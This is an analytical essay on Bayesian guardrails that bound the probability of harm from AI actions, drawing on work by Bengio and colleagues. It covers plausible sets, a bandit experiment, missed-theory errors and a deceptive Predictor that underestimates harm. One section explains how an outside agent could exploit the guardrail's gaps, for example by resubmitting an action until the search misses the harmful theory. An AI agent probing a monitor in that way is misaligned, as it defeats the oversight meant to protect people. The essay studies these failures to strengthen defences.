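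The protein theories have the same structure. Suppose forcing A up to 2 causes harm if B then exceeds 2. The probability of harm is 15.9% if A activates B and 2.3% if B activates A. The average is 9.1%, just under the threshold, but the probability under the theory that A activates B is well over it.

Bengio and colleagues use the posterior to decide which theories are plausible enough to include in the risk bound, because someone can always invent a theory that predicts disaster.

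### Independent observations

They begin with the *i.i.d.* case, in which each observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. They assume that the theories are countable (they could be listed one by one), that no two give the same distribution over observations, and that the true theory τ* has a positive prior probability. Doob's 1949 theorem then implies that the posterior probability of τ* tends to 1 as data accumulate, so from some point on τ* is the most probable theory.

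How quickly the posterior comes to favor τ* over a rival theory τ depends on how much their predictions differ. With each observation, the log of the ratio of τ*'s posterior probability to τ's grows on average by KL(τ*||τ). If this divergence is 0.02 nats, the ratio takes about 350 observations to grow by a factor of 1,000.

The guardrail picks the theory τ' with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, P(τ | D) × h(τ). Once τ* has become the most probable theory, h(τ') is at least as high as h(τ*). The proof takes two steps:

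P(τ* | D) h(τ') ≥ P(τ' | D) h(τ') ≥ P(τ* | D) h(τ*)

The first inequality holds because τ* has the highest posterior, and the second because τ' has the highest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives the result.

This bound is simple, but it holds only after some number of observations that cannot be determined from the data. It also assumes that all theories are distinct, which rules out ties like the one between the protein stories. If A really activates B but the biologists' prior favoured the opposite story by nine to one, measurements of undisturbed cells would never change those odds. The products would be 0.1 × 0.159 = 0.016 for the true story and 0.9 × 0.023 = 0.021 for the false one, so the guardrail would pick the false story and estimate the risk at 2.3%.

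### Observations that depend on earlier ones

An agent's observations are not independent draws, because its own actions affect what it sees next. In this more general case, a theory assigns a probability to each new observation given all the earlier ones. The true theory may never become the most probable, but Bengio and colleagues show that its posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior.

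Let W be one divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. If the observations come from the true theory, W is a *supermartingale*, meaning that it does not increase on average. For example, suppose a coin is fair, and a rival theory with the same prior gives heads a probability of 90%. W starts at 2. After heads, the posterior of the true theory is 0.5/1.4, so W is 2.8. After tails, it is 0.5/0.6, so W is 1.2. The average is still 2.

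The same holds in general. Let p*(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and let m(z) be the posterior-weighted average of the probabilities that all the theories give to z. By Bayes' theorem, observing z multiplies W by m(z)/p*(z). Averaging over draws from the true theory weights each ratio by p*(z), which cancels and leaves the sum of m(z) over the observations the true theory allows. This sum is 1, or less if the true theory rules out some observations that its rivals allow, so the average of W stays the same or falls.

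The next step uses Ville's inequality (1939), which *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes as a generalisation of Markov's inequality. If a nonnegative supermartingale starts at W_0, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most W_0/λ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose price does not rise on average. If the price could grow by a factor of 1/δ with probability above δ, an investor could expect to profit by buying the stock and selling when it did.

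Setting λ = W_0/δ gives the central result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. A system can therefore check its theories after every observation without weakening the guarantee.

The result is also nearly the best possible. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of 5% and its only rival gives it 100%. If the true theory is right, that observation still occurs one time in twenty. When it does, a true theory with a prior of 1% drops to a posterior of 0.05%, and it stays there if the two theories agree about everything afterwards.

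### The plausible set and the cautious bound

One way to use this result is to multiply each theory's posterior by its harm probability, divide by δ times the prior of the true theory, and take the largest value. This bound is valid but often useless, because it can exceed 1. With δ = 5% and a prior of 1% on the true theory, a single theory with a posterior of 1% and a harm probability of 10% gives a bound of at least 2.

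A better bound restricts attention to the credible theories. Rank the theories by posterior, from most to least probable. The *plausible set* contains the theory in place n if

P(τ_n | D) ≥ α × [P(τ_1 | D) + ... + P(τ_n | D)]

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The *cautious bound* is the highest harm probability that any theory in this set gives to the action.

Suppose five theories have posteriors of 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and give an action harm probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.1%, 1% and 40%, respectively. The average is about 0.6%. The cautious bound depends heavily on α:

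| α | Plausible set | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | first three theories | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | first four theories | 1% |
| 0.005 | all five theories | 40% |

The set is finite, because each additional member multiplies the set's total posterior by at least 1/(1 − α), and the total cannot exceed 1. If the top theory has half the posterior, the set has at most 14 members when α is 0.05 and at most about 700,000 when α is one in a million.

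If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the plausible set at all times. This is because, with that probability, its posterior stays above α, and the sum in brackets is at most 1, so it always passes the test. The cautious bound is then at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action at every time.

This set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which used it to build an AI system that imitates a human, and proved that the correct model of the human stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that model's prior. Their system took the lowest probability that any model in the set gave to an action, while the guardrail takes the highest probability of harm.

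### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. There are therefore 1,024 theories, and the system can compute their posterior exactly. The reward for pulling an arm is its number of rewarded features plus Gaussian noise with variance 1.

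If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit roughly equals the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. Pulling an arm whose average reward equals the limit causes an explosion half the time. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and it also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

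They ran 10,000 episodes for several values of the threshold C with four guardrails:

- One knew the true theory. It had almost no deaths at low thresholds but many at C = 0.1, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls adds up to a 93% risk over the episode.
- One averaged harm over the posterior. It had no deaths at low thresholds and frequent deaths at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth.
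- One used the i.i.d. rule, although its assumptions do not hold here. It was very conservative.
- One used the cautious bound, and its results depended strongly on α.

With α close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every arm, so both deaths and rewards were low. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. The extra risk raised rewards up to a point, but at C = 0.1 deaths came so early that rewards started to fall. For middle values of α, the cautious guardrail performed much like the averaging one, sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

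They also measured how often the cautious bound was at least as high as the true risk when an agent chose arms at random. For large α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. This is misleading because most of the overestimates were for fairly safe arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, the bound was usually too low when α was large. At α = 1, the plausible set contains only the most probable theory, which is often wrong early in an episode.

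The experiment confirms that α determines how cautious the guardrail is, but it doesn't show that the cautious bound is a better rule than averaging. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with δ = 5% requires α below about 0.00005, which is at the conservative end of the range. The theorem probably guarantees little or nothing at the values of α that let the agent earn much reward.

### Whether the true theory has prior weight

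All of these results assume that the true theory is among the candidates and has a positive prior. Otherwise, the posterior may not settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a system that considers only two theories, one that favors heads and one that favors tails by the same amount. Suppose each theory gives its favored side a probability of 70%. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which makes one theory about 10^37 times as probable as the other. As the tosses continue, the more probable theory switches infinitely often. If only one of the theories predicts harm, the cautious bound will swing between high and low values.

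*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the guarantee is circular because it assumes the candidate theories include an adequate model of the world, and checking this is as hard as the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. I.i.d. data offer a partial fallback, since the posterior then concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth in KL divergence. But the candidate that best predicts ordinary data may be badly wrong about rare harms.

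Still, the charge of circularity seems too strong. The designers need to know only that the true theory is somewhere in the set, not which one it is, and Bengio's choice of all computer programs makes this believable. But such a broad set leaves the true theory with less prior weight. If the prior halves for every extra bit, a true theory 1,000 bits long has a prior of about 10^(−301), and a guarantee with δ = 1% requires α below about 10^(−303).

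Designers also have to choose α without knowing the prior weight of the true theory. Cohen and colleagues call this a main weakness of their results and say they have no general guidance. They do suggest collecting data first and then using the posterior as a new prior, which could greatly raise the weight of the true theory.

Another way to avoid the problem is to compare each theory's posterior with its prior. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always belongs to the set of theories whose posterior is more than δ times their prior. This needs no estimate of the true theory's prior weight. But even a theory that was very improbable at the start stays in the set unless the data lower its probability enough, so a guardrail based on the set could be far more cautious.

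Their approach also helps when the theories are not countable. In the two-mode example, a theory is a real number, and each number has probability zero, so the condition on α can never hold. A designer could round the numbers to a fine grid, but the truth would then probably lie between two grid points. The ratio of posterior to prior is still defined for continuous theories, because it can be a ratio of densities.

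### Whether someone has specified harm

Every theory also has to be able to assign a probability to harm, and people disagree about what counts as harm even in simple cases. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes causal accounts, in which a decision harms someone if it causes the harm, from counterfactual accounts, in which it harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Suppose a drug damages a patient's liver, but without it a second drug would have done the same damage. The first drug is harmful on a causal account but not on a counterfactual one.

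Bengio and colleagues assume that someone has specified harm, perhaps in ordinary language, and that the posterior covers the possible interpretations. The cautious bound would then use the most pessimistic interpretation in the plausible set. This is a sensible way to treat ambiguity, but ordinary observations may give little evidence about which interpretation is correct, so the posterior weights on the interpretations could depend mainly on the prior.

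They discuss one such case, in which one theory is about when harm occurs and a rival is about when a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor works, the two theories predict the same data and their relative weights stay fixed. If α is small enough, the plausible set will very probably contain both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. But after a successful attempt, the recorded data would favour the wrong theory.

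### Overcaution

The bound only has to be at least as high as the true risk, so a guardrail that blocks everything would meet this requirement. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that, even with an arbitrarily large dataset, simple theories consistent with the data might classify harmless actions as harmful, and they list this first among their open problems. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio asks for "moderate overcautiousness", an estimate that is not too low but not massively too high either.

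The problem is worst for actions that nobody has tried. A theory can copy the true one but add that a certain untried action will be catastrophic. If the addition takes k bits, the copy's posterior will stay 2^(−k) times that of the true theory, whatever else the system observes. With the 1,000-bit theory above and α just below 10^(−303), once the true theory has most of the posterior, the plausible set can include copies with about 1,000 extra bits. That is about 125 characters of plain text, enough to describe a great many actions. A guardrail with this guarantee would probably block almost anything new.

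Treating a later posterior as a new prior makes the guardrail less strict. If the true theory has half of the posterior by then, α can be just under 0.5%, which excludes copies with more than six extra bits. But the designers don't know which theory is true. If the untried action really is catastrophic, the true theory is the one with the extra bits, and the larger α would exclude it.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. If a theory predicts that an action is certain to be catastrophic and the mentor takes it safely, the theory is ruled out. A theory that predicts a 1% chance of catastrophe each time is harder to dismiss, since it takes about 2,000 safe demonstrations to reduce its weight by a factor of a billion.

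The imitation learner shows how a mentor might work in practice. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients, with about half a million possible models of the agent's choices and α set to 10^(−14). The AI system made a choice itself when the plausible models agreed and asked the agent when they did not. Over 20 runs with about 12,000 requests each, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left. The theorem's limit on how much the system asks is much looser, because it grows as 1/α³ and is around 10^50 for these settings.

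A mentor helps only with actions that a person is able and willing to demonstrate. People would want a highly capable AI system for many actions that no person has taken, and demonstrations would provide little evidence about the risks of those actions.

A more recent paper from the same research programme, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a guardrail that compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. The guardrail blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. Both probabilities are estimates of posterior averages, so this guardrail does not take the most pessimistic plausible theory.

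The comparison with withholding makes it more sensitive than the averaging guardrail in the bandit experiment. In the committee example, if the probability of harm is 0.1% when the system does nothing, the average of 6.1% means that answering multiplies the odds of harm by about 65, which a reasonable threshold would catch. But if the dissenting theory had a posterior probability of one in 100,000, the odds would rise by only 0.6% and the answer would go through, whereas the cautious bound with a small enough α would block it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also leave open whether the posterior contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

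## What happens to the risk bound when a theory is missed

The theorems about the cautious bound assume that the whole plausible set is available. A real system has only the theories its search has found, and missing one theory can lower the bound by a factor of ninety.

### A coating for water pipes

Suppose an AI agent proposes a new coating for a town's water pipes. Engineers have tested the coating only in soft water, and the town's water is hard. Four theories fit the tests:

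| Theory | Posterior | Probability that people are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| The coating is stable | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| The coating wears away slowly | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| The coating flakes off when pipes corrode | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Hard water turns the coating into a poison | 0.02 | 0.9 |

With α = 0.01, the plausible set contains all four theories, because even the poison theory has more than 1% of the total weight. The cautious bound is therefore 0.9, and the posterior average harm probability is 0.020. Both are above 0.015, so a guardrail with that limit blocks the coating whichever it uses.

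If a sampler never finds the poison theory and draws the other three in the right proportions, the average falls to 0.002 and the cautious bound to 0.01. Both are under the limit, so the guardrail lets the coating through.

If the posterior is right, a thousand decisions like this one would lead to about 20 poisonings, but the sampler's average predicts 2. The sampler still scores almost perfectly on the usual measures. Dropping the poison theory adds −ln 0.98, or 0.02 nats, to the reverse KL divergence, about as much as making a bell curve 10% too narrow in two directions. The importance weights are all equal, so the effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of samples, is 1.

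The cautious bound drops ninetyfold here, while the average drops only tenfold. The cautious rule is meant to account for improbable theories that predict disaster, but reverse KL gives the smallest penalty for dropping improbable theories.

### The guarantee with an incomplete search

The argument that a missed theory undermines the guarantee has six steps:

1. The designers choose α below δ times the prior of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory then stays in the plausible set at all times.
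2. While it is in the set, the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true one.
3. The system takes its maximum over the plausible theories it has found, not over the whole set.
4. That maximum is still high enough if the search has found the true theory, or another plausible theory that gives the action at least as high a probability of harm.
5. Let η be the probability that the search has found neither. The bound can fail only if the true theory has left the set or the search has fallen short, so it holds with probability at least 1 − δ − η.
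6. Nothing in the sampler's output limits η.

The first two steps are the theorem that Bengio and colleagues proved. The remaining steps concern the search, and step 4 does not require full coverage. For example, a false theory that the coating reacts with chlorine, with a harm probability of 0.95, would block the coating just as well as the poison theory.

When the search misses some theories, every plausible theory it does find stays in the set, provided the system computes the relative weights correctly from the prior and the likelihood. The membership test compares a theory's weight with the total weight of itself and all likelier theories, and leaving theories out can lower that total but never raise it.

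Step 6 follows from Xu's proof that no finite number of density evaluations can certify that nothing is missing. Someone could still argue that η is probably small. If the prior is right, the chance that the truth lies among the missed theories equals their posterior mass, which is only 2% in the pipe example. With δ = 5%, the guarantee would fall from 95% to 93%, which most people could accept.

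This is a fair point, but it requires a figure for the missing mass, which designers do not have. If a guardrail's search missed 78% to 87% of its target, as the flows in Xu's tests did, the same formula would guarantee only 8% to 17%.

Another difference between the two probabilities is that δ applies to all actions at all times together, while η applies to one action. If each of a thousand decisions needs its own search, and each search independently has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 63%.

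Bengio acknowledges that the confidence a system can have after finding no harmful theory depends on the threshold and on "the goodness of our approximation".

### Exact sampling is not enough either

Even a sampler with no missing mass would rarely draw some theories in the plausible set, because they are so improbable. Suppose the true theory is 20 bits long and has a prior of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. With δ = 0.05, α must be below about 5 × 10^(−8). A theory at the edge of the set then appears about once in 20 million exact draws from the posterior.

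The true theory will usually have much more weight than that, but the guarantee also has to hold when it doesn't, and raising α soon makes that impossible. With α at one in a million, edge theories would be twenty times easier to draw, but δ would have to exceed 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

A fast sampler could make twenty million draws, and the system could store the theories and reuse them for every action. But 20 bits is less than three characters of text. At 40 bits, an edge theory appears about once in 22 trillion draws, and each further bit doubles the number of draws needed.

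A long run of harmless draws is therefore weak evidence. If a million exact draws include no theory that predicts harm, the harmful theories could still hold up to three millionths of the posterior (at 95% confidence), which is about 60 times α in the 20-bit example. Developers often train several networks from different starting points and compare their answers. Even if ten such networks counted as ten exact posterior draws and all agreed, theories that disagree with them could still hold about a quarter of the posterior.

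Bengio and colleagues themselves say that approximating the plausible set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone.

### Searching for harm on purpose

A better approach is to look directly for theories that predict harm. Bengio proposes training a network to sample from P(H | harm, a, c, D), the posterior over theories given that action a in context c causes harm. He compares these samples to the worst-case scenarios that occur to people and make them hesitate before acting.

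Under this distribution, the probability of drawing a theory is proportional to its posterior times its harm probability. In the pipe example, these products are 0.0006, 0.0006, 0.0008 and 0.018, so the poison theory makes up 90% of the draws instead of 2%.

The improvement is not always enough. If the poison theory had a posterior of only 5 × 10^(−8), it would appear about once in 45,000 draws instead of once in 20 million. The ordinary theories, which also predict a little harm, would still account for almost all the draws.

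To make the search more efficient, Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low temperature, which means raising the target to a power above 1 so that draws concentrate on its peaks. The result depends on which quantity is raised to the power. Squaring the product of posterior and harm probability raises the poison theory's share of draws from 90% to 99.6% when its posterior is 2%. When its posterior is 5 × 10^(−8), squaring makes the theory rarer, at about one in 700 million draws, because the ordinary theories have much larger products.

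Sharpening the product finds the theory with the largest product, which the i.i.d. rule uses. The cautious bound uses the highest harm probability among plausible theories, however small their posterior. Raising only the harm probability to a power is a better way to find that theory. If the search samples in proportion to the posterior times the cube of the harm probability, the poison theory makes up about 30% of the draws even at a posterior of 5 × 10^(−8). The search can then discard any theory that fails the plausibility test.

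These figures assume the sampler draws exactly from the sharpened target. In practice, it can also miss modes of this target, and lowering the temperature raises the barriers between them. Bengio and colleagues also mention annealing.

Still, asking about harm gives a search somewhere to start. An engineer who asks what would have to be true for a coating to poison people will soon think about what the coating breaks down into. Small random edits to a theory about how well the coating sticks may never lead to a theory about its breakdown products.

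If the search finds nothing, the designers still have to estimate η. Bengio hopes for heuristics good enough that a failed search "inspires confidence" that no harmful theory exists. Designers could test the heuristics by withholding known harmful theories and counting how many the search recovers, though known theories may be easier to find than unknown ones.

He would prefer a mathematical proof that no theory has a product above the threshold, and his collaborator David Dalrymple has proposed to pursue one. One possible method is *branch and bound*, which splits the theories into groups, computes an upper limit on the product for each group, discards the groups whose limit is below the threshold, and splits the rest. If no group remains, no theory has a product above the threshold, and η is zero for that action.

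Xu's result does not rule this out, because a proof can use the formula for the posterior, not just its values at selected points. For example, suppose the best theory found is 100 bits long and gives the data a probability of 2^(−1000). No theory can give discrete data a probability above 1, so with α at 5 × 10^(−8), no theory longer than about 1,125 bits can be plausible. This excludes infinitely many theories but leaves more than 10^338 shorter ones, which a practical proof would also have to exclude in very large groups.

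### Missing, spurious and inaccurate

Bengio divides the errors of a learned posterior into three classes: missing modes, spurious modes and locally inaccurate probabilities. He calls missing modes the serious danger, because they can make a system confidently wrong about harm. He adds that this would happen less often than with a system that keeps only one theory, as systems trained by maximum likelihood tend to do.

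His reasons are how each error affects the bound and whether training can find it. A spurious theory that predicts harm can only raise the bound, so the system may refuse a harmless action, but the correct theory remains in the set. Spurious theories also appear in the system's own draws, so developers can check them against the data and train the network to give them less weight.

A missed theory lowers the bound, and training doesn't correct the error because the network's own draws never include the theory. If someone proposed the theory from outside, developers could measure the error and correct it at once.

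Bengio describes inaccurate probabilities as cases where the network has the right theories but the numbers are slightly off. The cautious bound can be more sensitive to them than this suggests, because a theory is either in the plausible set or out of it. In the pipe example, the results for different weights on the poison theory are:

| Weight on the poison theory | Average risk | Cautious bound | Decision at a limit of 0.015 |
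|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.029 | 0.9 | Block |
| 2% (correct) | 0.020 | 0.9 | Block |
| 0.9% | 0.010 | 0.01 | Allow |
| Not found | 0.002 | 0.01 | Allow |

Underestimating the weight by a factor of about two leads to the same decision as missing the theory altogether, but this error is easy to repair. The poison theory still turns up in about nine of every thousand draws, so the system can compute its prior and likelihood and correct the weight. Designers can also allow for such errors by choosing a smaller α, although this does not help if the search never found the theory. With α = 0.005, a weight of 0.9% is enough to keep the theory in the set.

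### More data

Bengio notes that as data accumulate, the number of theories that fit them tends to shrink, in general exponentially. In the best case, the missed theory is one of those that stop fitting, and missing it does no harm. For example, if engineers test the coating in hard water and it holds up in every trial, the poison theory soon has negligible weight.

But more tests in soft water would not help. All four theories predict the same results there, so the poison theory would stay at 2% however many tests the engineers ran. They need an experiment in hard water, and nothing in particular would lead a system that has not found the poison theory to suggest one.

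More data can also make a stuck sampler less accurate. Suppose the poison theory is true and the engineers' data favour it slightly, by 0.02 nats per observation. After 500 observations, its posterior probability has risen from 2% to 99.8%, and a sampler that still has only the other three theories misses all of that mass. For a Markov chain, the larger dataset would also raise the barriers between theories and make a crossing less likely.

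At that point the engineers have some chance of noticing that something is wrong, because the data bear on the missing theory. The remaining theories predict these data worse than the poison theory does, by a total of about 10 nats. A good test of fit might detect this, even if it does not identify the cause.

### Theories that people have already written down

Bengio also suggests giving the system every theory that people have recorded, above all those in the scientific literature. The system can compute how well each one fits the data, keep the plausible ones and drop the rest, including conspiracy theories. It would then predict any harm that a person using a plausible published theory would have predicted. It could still miss theories, but only those that humans have missed too.

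This seems the best of the replies, because it brings in evidence from outside the sampler. It also fits a prior that favours short descriptions, since the system can describe a published theory by citing it. Picking out one of a hundred million papers takes about 27 bits, while describing a new theory might take thousands.

In the pipe example, a chemist may have published a paper about a similar coating that broke down in hard water. Once the system has the poison theory from that paper, it can compute that the theory is one thirtieth as probable as the leading one. The poison theory then belongs in the plausible set, and the bound returns to 0.9.

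Few published theories are complete enough to give a probability for a whole dataset. A paper about a coating, for example, does not cover most of what the system has observed. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong.

The system also has to translate theories from natural language into its own, and a poor translation may lose the part that predicts harm. Bengio proposes training the network so that its theories convert to natural language and back with as little error as possible. Experts could then also read the list of theories and notice when an obvious one is missing.

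A dangerous theory may also combine ideas that nobody has put together. One paper might describe how the coating breaks down, and another might show that the breakdown product is toxic. A hundred million papers make about 5 × 10^15 pairs, far too many to test one by one, so the system has to search among them and can miss this one.

Supplying human theories still leaves gaps where humans have no theory, and a system more capable than people would often work in those areas. These theories should therefore protect people best from harms an expert would have foreseen, and least from new ones.

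### More compute

In principle, more computation can drive the training errors to zero, which Bengio finds reassuring. The system can even keep training after someone asks it a question. Bengio compares this to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which improved on its network's first guess by searching through possible continuations of the game.

More computation should work well for correcting inaccurate probabilities, because the network already samples those theories, but it helps with missing theories only if some of it is used for exploration.

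Even then, designers do not know how likely an exploratory proposal is to reach the poison theory, so they cannot tell whether a billion proposals are enough.

The comparison with AlphaGo is only partly helpful, because nobody can list every possible theory about a new coating. A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, so a program can list every legal move and try any that its network wrongly rated low.

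### When an outside agent looks for the gaps

In Bengio's design, one network both proposes actions and checks them. He points out that a theory missing from the network's posterior is therefore missing from both steps. This is partly reassuring, because a system without the poison theory cannot choose the coating in order to poison people.

The proposer can still choose the coating because it is cheap. Since the proposer is also missing the theory, it cannot use that theory deliberately, but the chance of an accident is the same as for any other proposer that picks the coating for its price.

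The protection disappears when another system makes the proposals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues list a guardrail that double-checks the actions of separate and possibly unsafe AI agents as one of three main uses of their system. These agents may have theories that the guardrail lacks.

The guardrail's decisions alone may give an agent enough information to exploit its errors. Suppose the guardrail wrongly allows one harmful action in 10,000 candidates, and that this action earns the highest reward because nobody else can get anything like it approved. An agent that proposes actions at random will find it once in 10,000 attempts on average, but an agent that tries all 10,000 and keeps the allowed action with the highest reward will choose it every time. Reinforcement learning with the guardrail in place could have a similar effect, since only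 allowed actions earn a reward.

This changes the meaning of η. The chance that the guardrail's search falls short might be tiny when averaged over candidate actions but close to 1 for the action the agent chooses. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator".

Some precautions seem easy to implement. If the guardrail runs a new random search for each proposal and each search misses the harmful theory 10% of the time, an agent that submits the same action ten times has a 65% chance of getting it approved. A guardrail that stores every harmful theory it finds would allow the action only if the first search missed, and would catch most reworded versions too. Developers could also limit the number of proposals, or train their own agent to look for gaps before deployment, though for that training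 they would need an independent way to recognise harm that the guardrail misses.

### How LawZero's 2026 argument handles approximation error

LawZero, where Bengio and most of his co-authors on this work are based, has since produced a more formal safety argument. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues describe a neural network, the Predictor, that estimates the posterior probability that a statement is true. A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help answer a question, and the Predictor can average over them. In this design, a missed theory would be a statement that the Explainer does not propose and that the Predictor gives too little probability.

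They assume, without proof, that the Predictor comes close to the posterior. Specifically, they assume that as training continues, the share of deployment questions on which the two differ by more than some tolerance goes to zero, as does the tolerance.

From this they derive that, under the assumption, the share of questions with confident mistakes goes to zero. For a small number ρ, the Predictor makes a confident mistake if its answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the exact posterior probability is more than ρ away from that end. The share goes to zero because every such mistake involves a gap of more than ρ/2. The pipe example contains a confident mistake at ρ = 0.01, because the system's estimate is 0.002 and the exact posterior probability is 0.020.

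Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare questions, which limits this result. They compare this to established scientific theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions. A coating that engineers have tested only in soft water is a good example.

What counts as rare depends on the distribution of deployment questions. The assumption treats this distribution as fixed, but an agent that kept adjusting its proposals to the Predictor's gaps would change it. The paper excludes adversarial queries and finite-compute corrections to its accuracy claims from its scope.

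In practice, they recommend using conservative margins and abstaining when uncertainty is large. For example, if the approximation error is at most 0.005, a guardrail with a limit of 0.015 should allow only actions with an estimated risk below 0.010. This is sound when the size of the error is known. In the pipe example, the error is 0.018, and the guardrail would need a margin of more than 0.013 to block the coating. Abstention would not help either, because the three remaining theories agree that the risk is at most 1%, so the uncertainty looks small.

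They leave measuring this error to future work and suggest that an explicit estimator of it could adjust the guardrail's threshold. An estimator trained only on theories the system already samples would probably give a small error estimate here as well.

A missed theory also distorts the guardrail's comparison between releasing an answer and withholding it. If the probability of poisoning is 0.1% when the system withholds its answer, releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 20 under the exact posterior. If the sampler misses the poison theory, the estimated factor is about 2, so a guardrail that blocks answers with a factor above 5 would allow this one.

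The paper's main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm, as a deceptive system would. Bengio and colleagues group Predictors into bands by training loss. The probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous ones in any band before training, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share within a band. They argue that both numbers should be modest, because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards those errors.

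They exclude harms from isolated, honest errors, which a system makes because it had too little data or computation. A single wrong answer about a pipe coating seems to be one of these, so the theorem does not protect against it.

A missed theory that affects many decisions is harder to classify. The paper illustrates how rare coordinated errors should be with a chatbot guardrail that must make 10,000 separate errors to cause a severe harm. If each error had a 1% chance and they were independent, the probability would be 10^(−20000), though the paper notes that the theorem does not assume independence. But errors can be coordinated without anything aiming at the harm. If all 10,000 answers depend on one theory about how vulnerable people react, missing that theory can cause all the errors at once, with a probability of perhaps 1%.

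The paper's defence is that broad errors raise the training loss and so put a Predictor in a different band. But missing a theory with little posterior weight may add very little loss, such as the 0.02 nats in the pipe example. According to an appendix, the rarity argument weakens if the errors that matter for harm lie in directions where the loss is nearly flat, and omitting an improbable theory seems to be an error of this kind.

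Two of the design's requirements should reduce the risk. A minimum share of the training questions must be about harm, which gives errors on those questions more weight in the loss. And when a question involves a text that makes a claim, the Explainer must consider whether the claim is true. The second requirement is a version of supplying human theories and has the same limit, since it covers only claims that somebody has made.

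Bengio and colleagues also describe a test of their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Developers could search for such Predictors within a narrow band of training loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not establish it. For readers who doubt the theorem's assumptions, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result, in which the guarded system becomes as safe as one using the exact posterior when compute grows without limit. This result assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior, which does not happen if training never finds a theory that matters for the questions people ask.
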